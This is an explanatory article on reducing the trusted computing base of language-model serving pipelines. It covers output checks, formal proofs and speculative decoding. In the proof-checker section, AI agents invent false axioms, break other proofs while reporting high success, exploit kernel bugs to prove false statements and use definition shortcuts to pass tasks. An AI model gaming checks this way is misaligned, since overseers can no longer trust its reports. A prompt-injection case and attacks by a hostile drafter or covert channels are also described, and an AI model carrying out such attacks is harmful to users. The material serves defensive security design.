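# Shrinking the trusted computing base of AI deployment pipelines

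## The trusted computing base and the parts of an AI serving pipeline

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a computer system is the set of parts that must work correctly for a stated security property to hold. A part outside the TCB can behave in any way without breaking that property. Security engineers usually sort these properties into integrity (nobody wrongly alters the outputs), confidentiality (secrets do not leak) and availability (the service keeps running at acceptable speed).

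The idea of a trusted computing base (TCB) comes from military computing in the 1970s, and it applies equally to systems that serve language models. When somebody sends a question to a chatbot, a model writes the answer, but other software forwards the question, chooses the model, looks up documents, reuses earlier work, guesses ahead to save time and carries out actions. Much of this software comes from outside suppliers, and a fault in almost any of it could change the answer or expose the question. Shrinking the TCB means arranging the system so that its security depends on fewer of these parts.

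### Origins of the term

Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) reported that no commercial system could withstand a user who set out to subvert it. Every known team that had tried to break into one had succeeded. Anderson added that a failed attempt would only have left the system's security unknown.

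Nibaldi (1979), in *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, used the term for all the access control mechanisms of an operating system and required them to support a well-defined protection policy. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, described the TCB as the security kernel, the core that enforces the access rules, plus the "trusted processes" that are allowed to break them. Rushby's example of a trusted process is a print spooler. It reads files at every level of secrecy, so it runs at the highest level. It has to delete the files after printing them, but the kernel forbids a highly classified program to modify less classified files. Designers therefore exempted the spooler from this rule, which made it part of the TCB.

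In the 1980s the US Department of Defense built the concept into its criteria for grading computer systems, known as the Orange Book. The criteria defined the TCB as all hardware, firmware and software critical to protection, which was not supposed to depend on anything outside the TCB. If a vendor had added security to an existing product, the TCB could include most of the product.

Calling a part of a system "trusted" means that the system relies on it, whether or not the part is trustworthy. The word misleads many newcomers, and Red Hat's *What is a Trusted Computing Base?* (2021) suggests that "Powerful Computing Base" would have been a more accurate name.

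### A TCB belongs to a property and an attacker

A system's TCB depends on what the system should protect and from whom. For example, in one of Rushby's designs, a device sits between a computer and a network and encrypts everything the computer sends except the packet headers, which have to travel unencrypted through a bypass. The software on the computer's side is too large and complex to verify, and it might smuggle user data out through the bypass. Rushby therefore puts a small program called a "censor" in the bypass to check that the traffic looks like legitimate headers.

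For the property that user data never reaches the network unencrypted, the TCB consists of the censor, the encryption unit and the physical separation between the boxes. The large program on the computer's side is an untrusted component because the censor acts as a downstream check, which tests the program's output before anything else uses it. A hostile program could still leak a little information by encoding it in headers that look valid, and Rushby claims only that a fairly simple censor can reduce this leak to an acceptable rate. A hostile component's residual influence is whatever it can still change, learn or delay despite a working check.

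If the property is instead that messages arrive at all, the big program is back in the TCB, since it can drop every packet. A stronger attacker also enlarges the TCB. If the attacker can enter the room and rewire the boxes, the TCB also includes the lock on the door.

Anderson therefore advised builders to define the threats before designing anything. Skipping this step can make a TCB look small when it is not. The article *3 key considerations for your trusted compute base* describes a software team that boasted of reducing its TCB to one tiny, carefully checked component. A complete Linux distribution, which nobody had any more reason to trust than before, ran underneath and around that component. The team had in effect assumed that attackers would attack only the part it had labelled as the TCB.

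### Reference monitors and design principles

Anderson proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what is allowed. He required it to be tamper-proof, to run on every access, and to be small enough that people can analyse and test it completely. If it is too large for that, nobody can know whether it meets the first two requirements.

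He applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check turned off, including when it handled input and output for a user. If the operating system itself was counted as the monitor, the monitor had 200,000–300,000 instructions, too many to analyze completely.

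Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, turned this kind of experience into eight design principles, and four of them recur throughout the design of AI pipelines:

- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple. Errors that open a forbidden path do not show up in normal use, so people must find them by inspection.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because permissions can change in the meantime.
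- Least privilege: give each program only the powers its job requires.
- Least common mechanism: minimise the machinery that users share, since any shared variable may carry information from one user to another.

A fifth principle, "separation of privilege", means requiring two keys to open one lock, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. This is different from what "privilege separation" later came to mean.

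### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

Privilege separation splits a program so that the part exposed to attackers has few privileges and must request the rest from a small privileged part. The best-known example is OpenSSH, software for logging in to remote computers. Its server used to run with full control of the machine, so one bug in the code that handled network traffic could give an attacker that control.

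In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) divided the server into two processes. An unprivileged child process handles all network communication and starts with no access to the file system. For anything sensitive, it sends a request to a privileged parent process, the monitor. The monitor accepts only a short list of requests at each stage of the login and shuts down if it receives an invalid one.

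The interface is carefully designed to protect the server's secret key. At the start of a connection, the server must prove its identity with a digital signature, a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The server signs a cryptographic hash of the data exchanged so far, which is a short fingerprint built so that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same one. The child sends the hash to the monitor and gets a signature back. The key never leaves the monitor, so an attacker who takes over the child can request a signature but cannot steal the key.

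Privilege separation removed special privileges from 75% of the lines in OpenSSH's own code, or 67.7% when third-party libraries are counted. Provos and colleagues inferred that about two thirds of future programming errors would no longer give an attacker extra powers, though they called this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and it assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code. Past bugs are better evidence. The design would have contained several known flaws, including one in the compression library zlib that no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found. It required changing about 2% of the existing lines and adding some 3,000 new ones, with no noticeable loss of speed. OpenSSH's documentation now describes the separation as mandatory.

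An attacker who controls the child can still waste the machine's resources, open connections to the local network, or probe the monitor with malformed requests. The operating system beneath both processes also stays in the TCB.

### Why size matters

A small TCB gives attackers fewer targets and is likely to contain fewer bugs. Its size also determines whether proving it correct is practical. The standard example is seL4, an operating system kernel whose developers completed a machine-checked proof in 2009 that its C code matches its specification. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, the proof covered 7,500 of 8,700 lines of C and was itself 200,000 lines long. The whole project took about 25 person-years, of which designing and writing the kernel took just over two. The proof work exposed 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 found through earlier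 use. The proof assumed that the compiler, hardware, assembly code and start-up code were correct.

That is about 300 verified lines per person-year. Lie (2005), in *Reducing the Trusted Computing Base*, estimated that an ordinary application relies on millions to tens of millions of lines of code, including the operating system. Verifying one million lines at seL4's rate would take more than 3,000 person-years. Lie proposed moving only the security-critical component onto its own minimal operating system, which he estimated would cut the TCB about a hundredfold.

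AI is now greatly reducing the human work that proofs require. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, AI models translated the 1,276 formal statements of a textbook from one proof language to another and proved the translations faithful. They completed 97% unaided. People then solved six very hard statements in about two days of work, and the models finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that the verification alone would have taken people 2.5 person-years. A textbook is simpler material than a kernel, which has to deal with interrupts and hardware. Somebody must also still decide what a program should do before a proof that it does so is useful, and a small TCB makes that decision easier too.

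### One request through the pipeline

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's AI assistant where a parcel is and whether it can still go to a different address.

The request first reaches an API gateway, which forwards requests to model providers and relays their replies. A model-selection router then selects a model, often a cheap one for easy questions and an expensive one for hard ones.

Next, a prompt template wraps the customer's words in fixed text, such as the shop's instructions and markers that show where the customer's message begins and ends. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, the units a language model works with. Each token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and has a number in a fixed vocabulary. Retrieval searches the shop's documents for relevant passages, perhaps the delivery rules, and adds them to the prompt. These passages go through the tokenizer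 too.

At this point instructions and outside data are in the same stream of text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) explains that nothing then prevents an outsider from placing instructions in the data, which is called prompt injection. In the paper's example, a coding assistant receives a bug report that also tells it to create a file called backdoor.py, and the assistant starts to do so.

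Caches save the system from repeating work. A semantic cache returns an old answer when a new question is similar enough in meaning, so no model needs to run. For every token it processes, a language model computes lists of numbers called keys and values, which it uses in a step called attention when it processes later tokens. A KV cache stores these keys and values so that the model need not recompute them. Some services reuse them across requests that begin with the same text.

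If no stored answer fits, the system writes a new one token by token. A small, fast model called the drafter may propose the next few tokens. The target model, whose answers the service promises to deliver, accepts or rejects them. To do this, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "Your parcel has left our", for example, it might give 0.8 to "warehouse" and 0.1 to "depot". The sampler picks a token according to these probabilities and the operator's settings and adds it to the text. The cycle then repeats.

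To find the parcel, the assistant needs the shop's order records. The model writes a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a function and its inputs. The tool layer runs the function and returns the result to the model. It would also make any change to the delivery address, so its errors have effects outside the conversation. An agent is a model that works through repeated tool calls, and developers disagree about whether the model itself belongs in the TCB.

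Real deployments vary. Many have no drafter, and a semantic cache may sit inside the gateway.

### Distrusting outputs and distrusting code

Checking a component's output does not limit what its code can access. Suppose the target model tests every token a drafter proposes and rejects any bad ones. If the supplier delivers only a file of numerical weights, which the operator's own software loads and runs, the main risk is the drafter's proposals. But if the drafter comes with code that runs in the same process as the target model, that code can write to the target's memory. It could alter the target's probabilities, the KV cache or the test itself while still proposing good tokens. Nibaldi made the same point about operating systems, where untrusted software inside the privileged region can subvert the controls, however well designed they are.

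Taking such a component out of the TCB therefore requires isolation as well as a check. OpenSSH uses separate processes for isolation, and Rushby's encryption device uses separate boxes. On rented hardware, whoever runs the host machine can normally read and change everything on it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region that the processor isolates so that the host's operator cannot normally read or alter its contents. Red Hat describes this as removing the host from the application's TCB for confidentiality and integrity. The application still depends on the host for availability, because the operator can switch the machine off.

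A remote user also needs evidence that the TEE is running the right program, which attestation provides. The processor computes a hash of the code in the TEE and signs it with a protected key, and the user compares this hash with that of the code they expect. This adds the processor and its manufacturer to the TCB. A matching hash identifies the code but doesn't show that it is free of bugs, and a TEE doesn't isolate the programs inside it from one another. If an operator loads the target model, a supplier's drafter code and a tool library into one process in a single TEE, the host is removed from the TCB but all three components remain in it.

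## When a later check makes a component safe to distrust

Isolation keeps a component's code away from the rest of the system, but the component's outputs can still do harm. A trusted check on those outputs can limit the harm and sometimes remove the component from the TCB.

In the general scheme, an untrusted component receives an input x and proposes an output y. A trusted check examines x and y and accepts or rejects y. If it rejects y, a trusted fallback computes an answer without the component. The fallback could always do the whole job, so the component is there only to save time or effort.

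Suppose the online shop's assistant needs the order record for parcel 4417, one of ten million. An index from an outside supplier proposes the record's position. The check reads the record at that position in the shop's own database and compares its parcel number with 4417. If the numbers differ, the fallback reads through the whole database.

To decide whether the index belongs in the TCB, a designer can ask what would change if an attacker who knows the rest of the system replaced it with the worst possible index. The assistant would still never receive the wrong record, but it might become very slow, because every lookup could end in a full search. The index is therefore outside the TCB for integrity, but inside it for availability unless the shop can tolerate the full searches.

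### Conditions for a sufficient check

Everything that reaches the rest of the system is either an output that the check accepted or one that the fallback computed. If both routes guarantee the property, it holds whatever the component does. This argument requires five conditions:

1. Every output passes the check. If the shop skips the comparison for repeat customers to save time, a hostile index can send those customers to any record.
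2. The check uses only trusted inputs. If the index supplies its own copy of the record and the check reads that copy, the index can write 4417 on somebody else's order.
3. The check is sound, meaning that it never accepts an output that breaks the property. A check that compared only the last two digits would accept parcel 8317.
4. The value checked is the value used. If the position stays in memory that the index can write to, the index can change it after the comparison.
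5. The fallback is affordable. A hostile index can make every proposal fail, so the shop must be able to run on full searches alone.

A sound check may reject some good outputs, but this only adds delay. On average, a request takes the component's time plus the check's time, plus the fallback's time multiplied by the share of outputs rejected. If these times are 10, 5 and 100 milliseconds and the check rejects a tenth of outputs, the average is 10 + 5 + (0.1 × 100) = 25 milliseconds, compared with 100 for the fallback alone.

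A hostile component might never reply, so the system also needs a time limit. With a limit of 20 milliseconds, the worst case is 20 + 5 + 100 = 125 milliseconds. An operator who has planned for 25 milliseconds will have far too few machines and may be tempted to switch the check off.

### Grades of check

Checks differ in what their acceptance means.

| Grade | What acceptance means | Example |
|---|---|---|
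| Exact | The output has the property | Comparing the record's parcel number with the one requested |
| Correct up to a stated error | The output has the property, except with a known small probability, whatever the component does | Freivalds' check of a matrix product, described below |
| Statistical | The component's outputs are usually good, at a measured rate | Recomputing a random 1% of answers |
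| Merely plausible | The output looks right to some judge | Asking a second language model to review the answer |

The check's stated error bound applies to each output, and it holds against an attacker because the check uses random numbers that the component cannot predict. A random audit gives weaker protection. If a component alters 500 answers and the operator recomputes 1% of all answers, the chance that every alteration escapes detection is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If the component alters only the one answer that matters to the attacker, the alteration escapes detection 99% of the time.

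Plausibility checks have no such bound. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a study in which language models reviewed faulty program specifications and missed a quarter of the failures. Those faults were accidental, but an attacker can try many outputs and submit one that passes the check.

### Residual influence

Even a sound check leaves a hostile component some influence. If N outputs are acceptable, the component chooses among them, and this choice can carry up to log₂ N bits. For example, a route planner that may return any of 1,024 acceptable delivery routes can send 10 bits with each route. If the planner has seen a 128-bit secret key and an accomplice can watch the vans, 13 routes are enough to reveal the key. If the accomplice can also tell when the fallback ran, the planner can fail deliberately as one more signal, which raises the limit to log₂(N + 1) bits.

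The planner could also choose routes that favour somebody, for example by always sending vans past the same petrol station. Designers can prevent this by accepting only one answer, such as the shortest route with a fixed rule for ties. But the check must then prove that no shorter route exists, which is much harder than confirming that a route reaches every address.

For free text, N is very large. If a reply has 20 places where either of two synonyms would do, it has 2²⁰ acceptable versions, so it can carry 20 bits without any change in meaning.

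A component can also leak data through the timing of its replies. If it replies after either 10 or 20 milliseconds, it sends one bit per reply to anyone who can measure the delay. The system can close this channel by releasing every reply after a fixed time, but then every reply is as slow as the slowest one. If the component has its own network connection, no check on its outputs can protect data it has already seen. Confidentiality therefore depends mainly on isolating the component and on what data it receives.

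The same questions apply to the drafter in a language-model pipeline.

### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). The ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n matrices A and B takes n³ multiplications of numbers. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much faster way to check whether a matrix C is their product.

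The checker picks a random list r of n zeros and ones and tests whether A(Br) = Cr. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes only n² multiplications, and the test does this three times, so one round takes about 3n².

A correct C always passes. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. The test passes only if Dr is zero in every row. With the other entries of r fixed, changing the j-th entry from 0 to 1 changes row i of Dr by that nonzero entry of D, so at most one of the two values can make row i zero. A wrong C therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and k independent rounds with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ.

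For n = 4,096, twenty rounds of the check take 60n² multiplications, or about 1 billion. That is about 1.5% of the 69 billion needed to compute the product the ordinary way. The probability that a wrong product passes is below one in a million.

The component must not be able to predict r. If it can predict that the first two entries of r are equal, it can add 1 to the first number in some row of C and subtract 1 from the second. Cr stays the same, and the wrong product passes. The checker must therefore choose r after it receives C. It must also take A and B from a trusted source. Under these conditions the component can't choose among several correct outputs, because A and B have exactly one product. It can still delay its answer or leak the matrices.

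The bound also assumes exact arithmetic. Language models usually run on rounded numbers, so A(Br) and Cr differ slightly even when the component works correctly. The checker then has to tolerate small differences, and a hostile component can hide errors within that tolerance. Whole-number arithmetic avoids the problem. Rounding causes the same difficulty for methods that prove which model produced an answer.

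### Certifying algorithms and proof-carrying code

A matrix product is easy to check on its own, but many answers are not. If the shop's index returns "not found" for parcel 4417, reading one record cannot confirm that the parcel is missing. But if the database is sorted by parcel number, the index can point to two neighbouring records, 4416 and 4418, and the check can confirm that no record lies between them.

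A certifying algorithm supplies evidence, called a "witness", with each answer. McConnell, Mehlhorn, Näher and Schweitzer surveyed these algorithms in 2011. For example, a program might report that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, with the witness 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. The user first confirms that 18 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which is 18, so no common divisor can be larger. The user relies on a few multiplications and this short argument, however complicated the program that found the answer is.

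George Necula's proof-carrying code, introduced in 1997, applies the idea to programs. Suppose an operating system is to run a stranger's code at full speed inside its kernel. It first publishes a safety policy, for example that the code may read and write only within a certain area of memory. A trusted program then derives from the code a logical formula that, if true, guarantees the code obeys the policy. The stranger supplies a proof of this formula, and a small trusted checker checks each step of the proof.

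The operating system does not need to verify who wrote the code. If somebody alters the code in transit, the formula usually changes and the old proof no longer fits. If the proof still fits, the altered code obeys the policy. The TCB consists of the policy, the program that derives the formula, the checker, and the hardware and software they run on. The proof guarantees only that the code obeys the policy, so code that stays within its memory area can still compute the wrong answer.

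### Proofs written by AI

This approach was long rare because proofs took so much work to write. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that language models are well suited to this work because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again. The model can therefore stay outside the TCB.

Lean and Rocq, two widely used proof assistants, separate finding a proof from checking it. In Lean, a person or a model writes in a convenient language and uses programs called "tactics" to search for proof steps. Lean expands the result into elementary logical steps, and a comparatively small program, the kernel, checks them. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) treats everything except the kernel as untrusted, because the tactics, the translation software and Lean's mathematical library together contain millions of lines of code.

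Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a large application of this method. Fuzz tests feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic and the company Theorem turned existing fuzz tests into formal statements about all inputs. The AI model Claude proved these statements for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that no input under 64 MB causes a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion at 239 entry points.

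The Russian news site OpenNET reported in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs come to about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Nobody has to read them. Once the kernel accepts a proof, its style and length make no difference to the program, so the model gains no influence by choosing one valid proof over another.

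Claude also patched some of the libraries when it found bugs, and those patches affect the program. A patch could make a library return wrong results and still satisfy a no-crash proof, so users of a patched library still need to review the change or prove a stronger property.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the machine code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves. Those 26,000 lines must still be trusted, and they are about three times the size of the seL4 kernel.

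Proving facts about machine code removes the compiler from the TCB, since a compiler bug would show up in the code being examined. The proof relies instead on a description of the processor and operating system. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, lists the assumptions behind one such proof for a program on an ordinary Linux machine, including a specific processor, an operating system that never refuses certain memory requests, and no interference from outside the process. Leip also points out that the proofs by Anthropic and Theorem are for RISC-V processors, while most people run the libraries on x86 or ARM.

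### Failures in and around the proof checker

A proof checker can protect a system only if the model cannot bypass it. Sun, Fong and colleagues learned this while building CryptoProver, which uses an AI agent to prove that encryption software is correct (*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, 2026). They removed the proofs from a verified library, leaving 1,178 gaps, and asked the agent to fill them. The agent reported success on 97.1% of the library's proof obligations.

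An audit found that 11 of the agent's proofs rested on axioms it had invented, all but one of which were false for some inputs. Five other proofs had broken proofs elsewhere in the library. The instructions had forbidden both inventing axioms and breaking other proofs. They had also forbidden changing the specification, which was checked automatically, and the agent complied with that instruction in all 451 rounds.

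Both kinds of failure break the conditions for a sufficient check. The agent invented axioms, so it supplied some of the facts that the checker accepted without proof. It could also break other proofs unnoticed, because the system did not recheck everything the agent's edits affected. Sun and colleagues then added automatic checks, including ones for new axioms and broken proofs. In a later run, the system completed the library's proofs in 11.4 hours for $467 in model fees. The library's original developers had reported that their work took three people five months.

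The kernel can also be unsound. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the kernel had failed to check one part of certain definitions. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the proof because of a different bug. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after somebody reduced the problem to a short example and reported it.

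*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that a later version of Lean fixed three more soundness bugs found by AI testing, and that an OpenAI agent had used one of them to write two separate proofs of a false statement. A kernel's good record with human users is therefore limited evidence of how it will hold up against models that search it for flaws. A second, independently written checker helps because an attacker then needs a bug in each, but de Moura stresses that users must keep both up to date.

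Some shortcuts lose the benefit of a small kernel. Lean's native_decide tactic proves a statement by running compiled code and accepting the result. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that this adds the entire compiler to the TCB, and that known compiler bugs have produced proofs of false statements.

The mathematics benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) uses a safer arrangement. The model works in one isolated container, and a program called Comparator examines its submission in another. Isolation matters because compiling a Lean file can run arbitrary code. Comparator starts from its own trusted copy of the theorem, confirms that the submission proves exactly that statement using only permitted axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. The kernel, Comparator and the isolation must still be trusted.

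### The specification remains trusted

Even a perfect checker cannot verify that the statement it checks is the one people care about. In an example from Tolmach and Klaus, a model had to translate a deliberately false claim into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

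Such errors are common when models write the statements. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose graduate-level mathematical statements compiled in Lean 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a research project in which AI agents got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition.

No program can remove this problem completely. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that faithfully translating mathematical prose, with all its ambiguities, is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. That result concerns translation in general, but for a particular theorem, experts can read the formal statement themselves. If it is right, they do not need the prose proof.

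A model can safely write some of the statements. CryptoProver's agent writes the intermediate claims that connect the code to its specification, but it cannot change the library's guarantees to its users. If an intermediate claim is too weak, the final proof fails. People therefore need to review only the top-level guarantees and the trusted definitions and axioms beneath them.

The specification also has to cover the kind of harm we want to prevent. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct, lists timing leaks among the risks its proofs do not cover. A program can meet every requirement on its outputs and still reveal a secret key through how long it takes to run.

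### Certificates for language-model pipelines

Most of what a language model produces has no formal specification, so *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) proposes verifying the structured computations around the model. A trust boundary separates the model from a layer of Lean code. The model only proposes answers and actions, and the Lean layer issues a certificate before the system releases an answer or carries out an action.

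A certificate is valid if Lean's kernel accepts it and it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms and a declared list of further assumptions. Koomullil sorts the further assumptions into unfinished mathematics, standard cryptographic assumptions, and judgments by people or machine-learning models. Mathematicians and cryptographers may eventually prove or formalise the first two kinds. Five assumptions of the third kind remain, including that a model correctly judges whether a passage supports a claim.

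One type of certificate concerns answers based on retrieved documents. A language model splits the answer into claims, and another model scores how strongly each document supports or contradicts each claim. Lean then proves that the weight of the contradicted claims is below a threshold. In a test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, the method caught every contradiction that Koomullil inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of answers.

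If a hostile model replaced the scorer, it could report full support for every claim, and Lean would correctly certify the arithmetic on false numbers. The scorer therefore stays in the TCB. Although the arithmetic is exact, the check as a whole is statistical, and its measured error rates apply only to an honest scorer on similar questions. Koomullil acknowledges that the guarantees are conditional, and an auditor can at least see from each certificate which judgments it depends on.

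Another type of certificate concerns actions. Before an agent changes a file, for example, Lean checks that the action satisfies written conditions. This check needs no model's judgment, so it comes closer to taking the agent out of the TCB. In a test with simulated files, it blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil injected, short of the 95% target he had set in advance. A list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%. The Lean check blocked no legitimate deletions or similar actions. The remaining third of the unsafe actions got through because the conditions did not rule them out, and the conditions that needed extending could be identified from the logs. Until somebody extends them, an attacker who can read the conditions can stick to unsafe actions that pass.

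## Draft models under exact verification

Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by having a small draft model guess several tokens ahead and the target model check them all at once. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) and *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method independently. According to *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Google uses it for the AI Overviews in its search engine, and widely used serving software such as vLLM and SGLang supports it.

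Both original papers prove that replies have the same probability distribution as replies from the target model alone, however inaccurate the drafter's predictions are, so the drafter affects only speed. The proofs don't cover a drafter that misreports its own probabilities. Such a drafter can control the reply, so the proofs alone don't put every drafter outside the TCB for integrity. Some newer methods also relax the acceptance rule to gain speed, which gives up the guarantee even when the drafter reports its probabilities correctly.

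### How the method works

To produce one token, the hardware has to read all of the target model's parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Scoring several tokens together requires reading the parameters only once, so it takes about as long as producing one token. Chen and colleagues' target model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and took 14.1 milliseconds per token, while their 4-billion-parameter drafter took 1.8 milliseconds.

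The system works in rounds:

1. The drafter proposes k tokens, one after another. For each, it computes a probability p for every token in the vocabulary and draws a token at random according to p.
2. The target model processes all k proposals in one pass. This gives its own probabilities q at each of the k positions and at the position after them.
3. The verifier goes through the proposals from left to right and accepts a token x with probability min(1, q(x)/p(x)). To do this, it draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and accepts x if r is below q(x)/p(x).
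4. At the first rejection, the verifier discards all later proposals and draws a replacement from the positive part of q − p. It subtracts p from q for every token, sets negative results to zero, and divides by the total so that the results add up to 1.
5. If the verifier accepts all k proposals, it draws one extra token from q at the next position.

A round therefore yields between 1 and k + 1 tokens. If the operator's settings make the output more or less random, the system adjusts q and p accordingly before the test. With k = 4, Chen and colleagues measured speed-ups of 1.9 to 2.5 times on summarising and programming tasks.

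### Why the output follows the target model

A token x can enter the reply in two ways. The drafter may propose x and the verifier accept it, which happens with probability

p(x) × min(1, q(x)/p(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)).

Or the verifier may reject a proposal and draw x as the replacement. The total probability of a rejection is 1 − Σ min(p, q), summed over all tokens. Since q adds up to 1, this equals Σ max(0, q − p), which is exactly the total that the verifier divides by in step 4. The division cancels, and x appears as a replacement with probability max(0, q(x) − p(x)). Adding the two cases gives

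min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, q(x) − p(x)) = q(x).

The same argument applies at each position, given the text before it, so the whole reply follows the target model's distribution.

Suppose the shop's assistant has written "Your parcel will arrive on" and only three tokens can come next:

| | Monday | Tuesday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model's probability q | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Drafter's probability p | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
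| Chance that the verifier accepts this proposal | 1 | 3/7 | 1 |
| Probability of "proposed and accepted" | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Probability of "replacement after a rejection" | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The drafter proposes Tuesday too often. The verifier rejects four sevenths of those proposals and replaces each with Monday, the only day the drafter proposes too rarely. Overall, it accepts 60% of proposals. This acceptance rate always equals Σ min(p, q), so it measures how closely the drafter agrees with the target model.

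### A drafter that lies

The proof assumes that the drafter drew x from the p it reported, and that the random number r is independent of x. Leviathan et al. and Chen et al. had no reason to doubt either assumption, because they ran their own drafters. The attacks and repairs below are derived from their acceptance rule and are not published experimental results.

Suppose the drafter is a supplier's separate program, which sends the verifier its proposals and their probabilities. The drafter reports the p in the table but always proposes Friday. The ratio q/p is 0.1/0.1 = 1, so the verifier accepts every time. The assistant then always says Friday instead of 10% of the time.

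If the drafter always proposes Monday, the reply is always Monday, but if it always proposes Tuesday, the reply is Tuesday 43% of the time and Monday 57%. An honest drafter proposes Monday, Tuesday and a third option with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The resulting mixture of replies equals q, so the rule is correct only on average over honest draws.

The drafter also controls the p it reports. It can report a probability of one in a billion for the token the attacker wants and spread the rest over other tokens. The verifier will then accept that token whenever the target model gives it at least that probability. Unless the operator removes unlikely tokens before sampling, this lets the drafter write almost anything. Even with such a cut-off, the drafter can pick whichever remaining token suits the attacker at each position, and changing one token is enough to make a delivery date wrong.

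A single misreported probability leaves no evidence, since a drafter that reports accurate probabilities would also sometimes propose Friday. The verifier could compare proposals with reported probabilities over thousands of tokens, but this statistical audit would miss a drafter that misreports only when it matters.

A drafter that can predict r can bias the reply even if its proposals match p exactly. It could predict r if both programs use the same random number generator with a known seed. Whenever r is below 3/7, the drafter proposes Tuesday, and the verifier accepts it. In the remaining cases, it proposes the three days in whatever proportions bring the totals to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. An audit of its proposals finds nothing wrong, but Tuesday appears in the reply 43% of the time instead of 30%.

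### Repairs

One repair is for the drafter to supply only the probabilities p, while trusted code in the verifier samples each proposed token using its own random numbers. The proof then holds for any p, even one an attacker designed. Operators already have this protection if they obtain only the drafter's weights, then run the drafter and sample from it with their own software. A separate drafter program would have to send a probability for every token in the vocabulary, then wait for the verifier's choice before working on the next position.

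Alternatively, the verifier can ignore the reported p and treat each proposal as certain, as if p(x) were 1. It accepts x with probability q(x). If it rejects x, it removes x from q, rescales the other probabilities and draws from them. Any other token y then appears with probability

(1 − q(x)) × q(y)/(1 − q(x)) = q(y).

This holds for each proposal separately, so how the drafter chooses no longer matters. If the drafter always proposes Friday, the verifier accepts Friday 10% of the time, and Monday appears with probability 0.9 × (0.6/0.9) = 0.6, as it should.

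This rule is slower than the standard one because the acceptance rate cannot exceed the target model's highest probability, which is 0.6 in the example. With the standard rule, the verifier would accept every proposal from a drafter that matched q perfectly.

The verifier's random numbers must be fresh and secret, and it should draw them only after the proposals arrive, as in Freivalds' check. Another version does not depend on secrecy. The verifier draws its own token from q at every position, using one random number assigned to that position, and compares it with the proposal. If they match, it moves on to the next proposal; otherwise, it keeps its own token and discards the remaining proposals. The acceptance rate is the same as before. The verifier's own token enters the reply in both cases, so a drafter that knew the random numbers could only make better guesses, which would speed up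 the system.

Verification is even simpler with greedy decoding, where the target model always outputs its most likely token and the verifier accepts a proposed token only if it matches. This test uses neither p nor random numbers, so misreporting p has no effect.

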